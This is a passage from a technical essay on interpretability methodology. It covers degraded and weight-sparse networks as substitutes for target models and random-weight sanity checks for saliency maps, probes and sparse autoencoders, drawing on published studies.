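| Pruning of language models | Facts recalled from memory | Use of supplied text, learning from examples in the prompt | Unclear, and less certain if the method adjusts the remaining weights |
| Pruning around one input | Whatever that input doesn't need | The response to that input | Closely on that input, not in general |
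| 4-bit quantization | Facts that the model knew less well | Nearly everything else, including interference | Yes, for factual recall |
| 2-bit quantization by standard methods | Nearly everything | Frequent tokens | No |
| Unguided noise on weights | Mechanisms in steep directions | Details in flat directions | Unknown |

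## Separately trained small and sparse networks

Researchers can also produce a worse network by training a second one from scratch and limiting its capacity with fewer layers, narrower layers or fewer connections. Like a degraded model, this network has a higher loss than the target, but the two may share only a general design and training data, and sometimes the data differ too.

### A copy or a separate network

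*Dmitry’s Koan* lists model size among the possible dials, but Vaintrob calls the step from one generation of Claude to the next a "fundamentally different complexity dial" from his natural degradation. He would call it a massive triumph if a feature-by-feature explanation of Claude 5 performed as well as Claude 2, and an even bigger one if it performed as well as Claude 5 degraded to Claude 2's loss. He doesn't say why, but presumably it is because the degraded Claude 5 still runs on Claude 5's own circuits, whereas Claude 2 may reach the same loss by other means. He also thinks it fairly likely that a Claude 5 degraded this far would still do well on Mathematical Olympiad problems.

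A family of separately trained networks can meet some of the requirements for a good degradation. If the target is the largest member, the family's losses can range from near the loss of guessing down to the target's. Nobody builds the networks around a particular hypothesis. Training has also adapted each network's parts to one another, so its activations are normal for it. If reducing capacity removes the least-used skills first, as Michaud and colleagues propose, a small network should keep the common ones.

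A separately trained small network can't meet the requirements that concern the target itself. A network with 6 layers of width 512 and one with 32 layers of width 4,096 have weight lists of different lengths, so the distance between their weights is undefined. As with networks trained from different seeds, a particular head in one need not have a counterpart in the other. Most importantly, the small network's circuits are not guaranteed to be a subset of the target's.

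### Ways of limiting a network

Removing layers can make an algorithm impossible, not just less accurate. The clearest example is the attention-only transformer, a toy language model without feed-forward layers that often has just one or two layers. The usual induction circuit takes two steps to predict "Plen" when "Zorvik" reappears after an earlier "Zorvik Plen". A head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Plen" is marked as following "Zorvik". A head in a later layer then attends to the token with that mark and copies it. A one-layer network has no earlier layer to do the marking. It can learn that certain words make others likely, but only for pairs that appeared in its training data. Failing to find induction heads in a one-layer network is therefore not evidence about whether a larger model has them.

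A small network can become fluent if it is trained on simple text, such as the short English stories in SimpleStories, because it has less to learn. But its loss then can't be placed on the same scale as the target model's. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured the loss of a small model of Python code as 2.34 nats on Python, 3.70 on SimpleStories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. The model's vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, so even a uniform guess has a loss of 7.6 nats, and its losses can't be compared directly with those of the Pythia models.

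Distillation brings a small network closer to a particular target. The small network, called the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. It minimises

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 6%, the student learns both figures, while ordinary training would only tell it that "Mary" came next. This makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's than those of an independently trained network, but the formula contains no term for what happens inside. A student with half the layers has to merge steps or skip them. It could lack the teacher's backup heads entirely and pay almost nothing for it, because backup circuits barely change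 the average loss. An experimenter who wants to use a student in place of its teacher would therefore have to compare their circuits task by task, with the same interventions on both.

### Why a narrow network can be harder to read

Small networks are attractive for interpretability because there is less in them to explain, but making a network narrower can also make it harder to interpret. A feature is usually understood as a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. A network with fewer dimensions than features has to let these directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

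Suppose a network tracks three rare properties of a text: it is in French (A), it is about chess (B), or it quotes a law (C). With three neurons, each property can have its own. With two, the best arrangement is to spread the directions evenly around a circle:

$$a = (1,\,0),\qquad b = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network computes a reading for each property by taking the dot product of the activations and that property's direction. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. If A and B are both present, their readings fall to 0.5 each. But when each property independently occurs in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%, so packing three properties into two neurons causes little error on average.

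Ablating a neuron does more damage in the narrower network. In the three-neuron network, switching off the first neuron removes A and leaves B and C unchanged. In the two-neuron network, it removes A and also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Narrowing the network has created the kind of side effect that a degraded model is supposed to eliminate.

The overlap has a known minimum. Among m directions in d dimensions, with m greater than d, at least one pair must satisfy

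$$|\cos\theta| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

which gives 0.5 for three directions in the plane. For 10,000 features, the minimum is 0.043 at width 512, the width of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, and 0.012 at width 4,096, that of the 6.9-billion-weight one. Even if the wider model had 100,000 features, its minimum would be only 0.015. Nobody knows how many features either model has, and a small network can also respond to a shortage of space by dropping rare features altogether. But the calculation shows that a tenfold smaller inventory of features doesn't by itself make a narrow network tidier.

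### Training with most weights at zero

A network can have few connections and still be wide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and other OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so they expected such a network to represent concepts separately.

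Most of their models have eight layers of width 2,048 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most places in the network.

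The models have one part that isn't sparse, a full table of how likely each token is to follow any other. The network adds the table's values directly to its output scores, so the sparse weights don't have to store token pairs. The circuits under study therefore lack one of the most common functions of an ordinary transformer, which makes them cleaner but less representative.

To measure how easily they could isolate a behaviour, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. A circuit consists of nodes (single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer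 reads from or writes to the residual stream) and edges, the nonzero weights between them. The researchers measured circuit size as the number of edges, averaged over the tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the limit on its weights) with the same loss on Python. Counting edges somewhat favours the sparse model. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one has only those that remain after training.

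The smallest example is the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron activates on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the whole network, so a researcher might have found the circuit without knowing the task. A circuit for nested lists was less self-contained, with 283 edges for six channels. The team took about a day to work out each of three such circuits, which it had chosen because they looked simple.

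A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. The OpenAI team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" but presents it as something to tolerate for the sake of clean circuits. The benefit he names is certainty that no leftover weights connect unrelated features.

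### From the sparse network to a dense one

Nobody will deploy these sparse models, so their value depends partly on what they reveal about dense ones. The OpenAI team used the nested-list circuit to check whether a finding about a sparse model also applied to dense models. To decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, the sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. In a very long list, the few opening brackets contribute less to the average, so the model should close a nested list as if it were flat. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

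This is a good use of a separate network. It suggested an algorithm that implied an unexpected error, and the researchers could look for that error in other models without examining their internals. The evidence about the dense models is still indirect, because they might fail on long lists for another reason. The paper also reports that sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds do, but this similarity in behaviour doesn't show that their mechanisms are similar.

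The researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with small translators that convert either model's activations into the other's before every attention and feed-forward layer. The training penalised bad translations and any change in the output when a text went through the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. Bridges therefore constrain the intermediate stages as well as the final output, whereas distillation constrains only the final output.

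They tested the bridges with two changes. The first involved a channel in the sparse model that indicated the type of quotation mark. They took a string that had opened with a double mark, worked out how this channel would differ if the mark were single, and translated the difference into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. The second was a similar change to a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon, and it had a weaker effect.

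A bridged model is between a copy of the target and a separate network, because it has its own weights but its activations correspond to the target's layer by layer. The experiments show that the dense model has directions for these two properties and that its output depends on them. They don't show that the dense model computes one layer from the previous one with anything like the sparse model's nine edges, because bridges constrain the activations between layers but not the computation inside each layer. The researchers call these results preliminary.

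### When the small circuit is not the network's own

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, with English tasks instead of code. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and again found that sparse models mostly had smaller circuits. All three sparse models did on two of the tasks, and two of them did on the third, which was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that the networks did not really use them.

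One test used a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the network never learned, although that circuit needs more nodes.

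In other cases, the extracted circuit performed a real task differently from the full network. One attention head in the full network attended specifically to the earlier name. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens and relied on signals that were strong only at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, a node that was active for male names in the full network responded to female names in the circuit.

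The most informative test used a simplified version of indirect object identification, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On such sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only because the genders differ. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the required loss, but many of these found circuits that used only the second rule. Those circuits failed whenever both names had the same gender. The full network chose the right pronoun in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been using that rule.

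Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The search optimises for low loss and few nodes, and it can find combinations of thousands of nodes whose removal happens to move the output in the right direction. Part of the effect comes from a step that rescales activations to a standard size, which amplifies the small signal left when most nodes are off. When Drori froze the scale at its value in the full network, the circuits became much larger, but they did not reliably generalise better. One commenter proposed a stricter test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to switch off.

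Drori's version also switched nodes off completely, whereas the OpenAI team had set them to their average value. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The OpenAI team had checked that ablating their circuits in the full network badly damaged performance on the task. Their circuits are therefore unlikely to be pure inventions, but they could still omit parts that the full network uses, or use them differently.

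Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The rule counted as an explanation if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%. The strictest version required a weight to meet this standard reliably across ten further samples of text.

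| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.4% |

This supports the claim that sparse training itself makes a network more readable, independently of any search for circuits. In the OpenAI model, one neuron that responds to numbers has separate incoming weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules rarely depend on tokens more than two or three positions away, and even in the best model most nonzero weights have no such rule.

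### Interpretability against scale

Pythia's 70-million-weight model reached only 0.4%, which suggests that smaller models aren't necessarily easier to understand. An older conjecture may explain why. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post by Evan Hubinger, describes the view of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, though Hubinger warns that this is his own interpretation. On this view, very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat more capable models are messy because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisp, until somewhere around human level they turn into equally crisp but alien ones.

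If this is right, a small network isn't a simplified version of a large one. Where the large one has a feature for dogs, the small one may have a feature for brown fur on grass, and explaining that feature perfectly would reveal little about the large network. The post's evidence is that Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about 7 million weights to AlexNet's 60 million. The example therefore concerns ability rather than size, and it even counts against the idea that a network needs more weights to have clearer concepts. The two networks also differ in design, so this one comparison is weak evidence.

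The OpenAI experiments varied these factors separately, with circuit size as the measure of interpretability:

| Change to a weight-sparse model | Loss on Python | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

Only the change in width fits the conjecture, since the wider model is both better and easier to read. Removing connections makes the model worse but easier to read, while more training makes it better but harder to read. Circuit size isn't quite what Olah had in mind, since a small circuit can be built from confused concepts. Still, the results in the table suggest that neither size nor ability alone determines how readable a model is. Width seems to help because it gives features room to stay separate, as the two-neuron example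 suggests. But among the dense Pythia models, the larger ones used more components for the same task, so width doesn't guarantee small circuits when the number of connections grows with it.

Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than researchers in this area assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described with about as few active feed-forward neurons as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. Where this works, researchers can study the target model directly and have less need for a specially trained substitute.

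### Which experiments suit them

Small and sparse networks are the best available subjects for complete reverse engineering. When a circuit has nine edges and its parts have 41 in total, a researcher can account for every edge and identify what is left over. Researchers have no prospect of doing this in an ordinary network of useful size. The resulting explanation applies to the network studied, and it is useful as proof that a transformer can carry out a behaviour in a particular way.

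Small and sparse networks are also good for testing methods. Drori could show that a search for circuits had gone wrong by comparing the circuit with the original node by node, which was possible because the network had only two layers. A method that finds nonexistent mechanisms in such a network deserves little trust in a model a thousand times larger. Success predicts less about larger models than failure does, because a method that works on a network with few connections can still fail on a dense one due to superposition.

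Separately trained networks can support a general claim about an algorithm if it appears across several sizes, seeds and training sets, although an artefact of the method can appear in all of them too. They can't establish that a particular circuit exists in the target. In the earlier bracket example, researchers suspect that six heads close brackets. Whether or not a sparse network has a clean bracket circuit, they still wouldn't know if those six heads close brackets in the target. But the sparse network could suggest a sharper test. If it estimates nesting from an average over the text and the target does the same, the target should make mistakes on very long lists, and strengthening the output of the six heads on those lists should correct them.

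## Networks with randomised weights

Researchers hope that a real result will survive in a mildly degraded model but disappear in a network with random weights, because such a network has no learned mechanism to find.

A network with random weights works as a negative control only for methods that can return a positive result on a network that can't do the task. It can't serve as a control for ablating the six suspected bracket heads, because a random model has no bracket accuracy to lose. But saliency maps, linear probes and SAEs produce output for any network, as do searches that optimise a circuit for a task. Chang and Bergen's search for bigram subsets, for example, had some success even on models with random weights.

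### Saliency maps that barely changed

The best-known use of this control is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested several kinds of saliency map on image classifiers. The simplest shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation computes nearly the same thing but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which makes the pictures look cleaner. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

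They ran three tests:

- **Cascading randomisation:** they gave new random weights to the layer nearest the output, then to the next one down, and so on to the input, and compared the map with the original at every stage.
- **Single-layer randomisation:** they randomised one layer and left all the others intact.
- **Label randomisation:** they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

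Maps changed substantially in these tests for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every layer of the classifier Inception v3 had random weights. After label randomisation, they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

For maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the test result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and the gradient is 2 for both, so the map shows 1.8 and 0.2. If randomisation changes the first gradient to −2, the map shows −1.8 and 0.2, and the bright pixel still has the larger absolute value. In the experiments, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed maps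 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

A small example explains how random weights can produce edges. Take a network that slides a 3-by-3 filter w over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where a is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Within a patch of uniform sky, all the a values are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the border between sky and roof the pattern of a values changes, and the gradient changes with it. The map can therefore trace the roof whatever the filter has or hasn't learned.

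### The task and the order of randomisation

A saliency map that doesn't change when the network's weights are randomised may still be correct. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a good map for a random network may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

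They therefore designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of classes, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the kind of test it had failed on ordinary photographs. Plain gradients also passed.

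Yona and Greenfeld judged example images by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accordingly treats a failed test as applying only to the combination of method, network and task tested.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the patches that a map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better under randomisation. Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests to the order in which the randomisation test randomises layers and to the way it compares maps.

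Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the randomised layers above receive no information about it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten inputs to a neuron are five times as large as ten others, and all twenty get random weights. When the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the small inputs make a larger one only about 6% of the time.

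Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of the classifier ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network had hardly changed, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either. As an alternative, they suggest bottom-up randomisation, which destroys the learned responses to the image first.

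However, the order of randomisation can't explain why guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same map at the end of Adebayo and colleagues' cascade, when no trained layer remained. The task and the edge-like patterns that the architecture creates by itself are better explanations for that result.

The usual similarity measure has a separate fault. It multiplies several terms, one of which is

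$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, so the measure rates them as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether an explanation responds to the weights, but not as a way to rank methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, likewise calls passing it the bare minimum.

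Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the randomisation test. The smooth version randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This made the gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another, so noise explains a small part of that difference.

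The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how irregular each one is, using the entropy ξ of its values, and calculates the relative rise when the whole network is randomised:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map after}) - \xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}$$

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. A method that always draws random dots has the same entropy both times and scores about zero, so it can no longer pass by being noisy. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. A high score only means that the map lost structure when the network's weights were randomised, and the original structure could still have been in the wrong place.

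### Networks that memorised random labels

A network with random weights differs from the target in almost every respect. A network trained on shuffled labels is a closer match, because it has learned from the same images and lacks only the connection between images and their true labels. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) used both as controls in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*.

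They trained Inception v3 on photographs of textures and fitted linear probes to an early layer to predict simple properties of an image, such as the share of orange pixels. The table gives the probes' mean squared error on images not used for fitting.

| Network | Cyan | Orange | Texture energy | Texture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
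| Trained on random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

The probes predicted cyan and texture energy even better from the activations of the label-memorising network than from those of the network trained to recognise textures, so the latter network did not learn these properties in order to recognise textures. A comparison with random weights alone would have suggested that it did. Learning any mapping from these images to labels apparently makes such properties easy to predict from the activations.

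The figures for random weights are suspicious. A share of pixels lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that always guessed 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. An error of 200,000 suggests a problem with the regression and doesn't show that the random network's activations lacked information about colour. When a control does this badly, researchers should check the fitting procedure before attributing the whole difference to training.

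Probe results also depend on the layer. Graziani and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits and randomised different shares of the labels. In the first layer, a probe for the digit's area worked equally well regardless of how many labels were random. In deeper layers, the probe became less accurate as more labels were randomised. Success in a deep layer is therefore at least weak evidence that the network has learned to tell digits apart, but success in the first layer is not.

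### SAEs on random transformers

The same question arises for SAEs, whose features researchers often present as concepts that a language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

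- the trained model
- a re-randomised model, with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a re-randomised model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matrix that produces the output scores
- the step-0 checkpoint, which has the weights from before training
- a control with trained weights, in which every token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so the network couldn't know which token it was reading

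For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model read the passages that most activated the feature and wrote a short explanation. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low compared with the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed activations were also often similar. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random network's loss is very poor with or without the SAE.

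The explanations suggest how this happens. One feature in a re-randomised model had the word "tasks" in all its top examples, and the language model described it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. A feature that recognises a single word would fit this description well enough to get a good score, even though the description sounds like an abstract concept. The trained model had at least one similar feature, which was described as relating to economic development and business and had the word "Development" in each of its top examples.

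To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four words has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it mostly stayed lower, and their features did not become more complex in later layers.

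The control's features had consistently high entropy and meaningless explanations, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The trained model differed in having a group of features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. Each was active on many different words that a single explanation still covered. Averaging the interpretability scores over all features hides this group.

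### The size of random weights

The comparison also depended on which random network served as the control. The two re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did, especially in the L1 norm (a measure of activation size) for the larger models. Training changes the size of the weights, and the re-randomised models kept the new size for each matrix, while the step-0 weights had their original size.

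A researcher who used only the published step-0 weights as a control would have seen a larger gap between trained and random networks and could have attributed all of it to learned features. Heap and colleagues suspect that weight size explains the larger gap, but none of their experiments varied size alone. Rescaling the step-0 matrices to the trained sizes and repeating the measurements would test this directly.

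### Where trained and random networks did differ

Two earlier studies found a difference between trained and random transformers, although Heap and colleagues often did not. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. This agrees with Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap is wider in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

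Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the type of data. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a feature that only recognises the word already looks meaningful. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand and therefore on many earlier moves, so no single token reveals it. A random-network control is probably most informative for such properties, because a feature can't appear to detect them just by recognising the current token.

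### Randomising the SAE

Researchers can also leave the language model intact and randomise part of the interpretability method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with SAEs on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One version froze the encoder at random values, and another froze the decoder. A third let the decoder directions move, provided their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

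This third version came closest to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations for one type of SAE, compared with 85% after full training, and its interpretability score for another type was 0.88, compared with 0.90. The completely frozen versions explained only 58% and 60%. They also did worse at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, scoring about 0.6 where ordinary SAEs scored a little over 0.7.

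A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still align closely with a real feature. For example, it can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a feature at right angles to it, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The near-random SAE could therefore have learned a good deal about real features, so its success is weaker evidence against the metrics than a frozen SAE's success would be.

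The SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE in one test. Researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify texts. At one sparsity setting, both SAEs were right 70% of the time. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The study also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Heap and colleagues mainly used TopK, so their results probably don't come from choosing an especially poor SAE.

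### A random network also computes something

An obvious objection is that a method may be correct when it finds structure in a random network, because the network still turns every input into activations in a consistent way. Adebayo and colleagues note that randomly initialised image networks can be surprisingly useful for classification, and that the architecture itself favours some patterns over others.

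For SAEs, a short calculation shows why structure can survive. Suppose an activation vector x combines a few features out of many, so that x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and D holds the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. If the embeddings already represent words in this form, an SAE can recover the words after a random layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create sparse structure of their own. An SAE could represent a small random network's output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it had real features.

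The objection is sound if the claim is only about what activates a feature. "This feature is active on the word *tasks*" can be true of both a random network and a trained one. But the objection doesn't justify the claim that training taught the model a concept of work, because the same description fits the random network, which had no training.

### What passing and failing mean

A method passes if its result disappears or changes substantially when the weights are random. Passing shows that the result depends on the weights, which is necessary but far from sufficient to explain what a network learned. Random dots, for example, pass the original saliency test. The artefacts that worry Vaintrob, in which an intervention combines pieces of several real circuits, would also pass, because those pieces exist only in the trained network. A random control therefore can't replace a mildly degraded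 model for detecting them.

If a method fails, its result is not evidence of learning beyond what the control preserved. This varies from one control to another:

| Control in which the result survives | What the result does not require |
|---|---|
| Weights from before training | Any training |
| Random weights of the trained size | Anything learned except weight size |
| The same, with trained embeddings | Anything learned outside the embeddings and output matrix, except weight size |
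| Only the top layers randomised | Anything the top layers learned |
| Training on shuffled labels | The connection between inputs and true labels |
| SAE with a frozen random part | Learning in that part of the SAE |

Failure doesn't show that the target has no learned features, or that the method can't find them. The trained Pythia models had features that no randomised version matched, although this difference wasn't visible in the average scores.

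A single random network is a small sample because its score depends partly on its particular random weights. A researcher can randomise the trained network 19 times and rank the trained network's score among the 19 random ones. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a one in 20 chance of ranking first. This test requires training 19 more SAEs when the method uses them, but it adds little computation for a saliency map or a probe.

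## How the choice of degradation changes the conclusion

A checkpoint, a tempered sample, a pruned copy and a small network can all have a loss of 3.5 nats. Vaintrob suspects that networks with equal loss aren't interchangeable, in which case researchers can't simply use whichever takes the least work to produce. He writes in *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* that different experiments probably need different degradations. No published study seems to have compared all four at the same loss. The nearest evidence comes from networks that researchers trained in different ways and compared at equal loss.

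### Networks that behave alike at equal loss

OPT is a family of language models from Meta that share their training data and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of six OPT models, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt included two solved examples. Average accuracy depended almost entirely on perplexity, so a small and a large model with the same perplexity did about equally well. Such models also made similar predictions of individual tokens.

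In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested checkpoints on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against training loss. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve, as did those for 28 smaller models, each trained to completion. For average task performance, an unfinished large model and a finished small one therefore seem to be fair substitutes for each other.

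On four of the datasets, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. If a degraded model behaves like these models, raising its loss from 2.0 to 2.3 nats would leave it unable to answer exam questions, so there would be no such ability to study. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and tokeniser.

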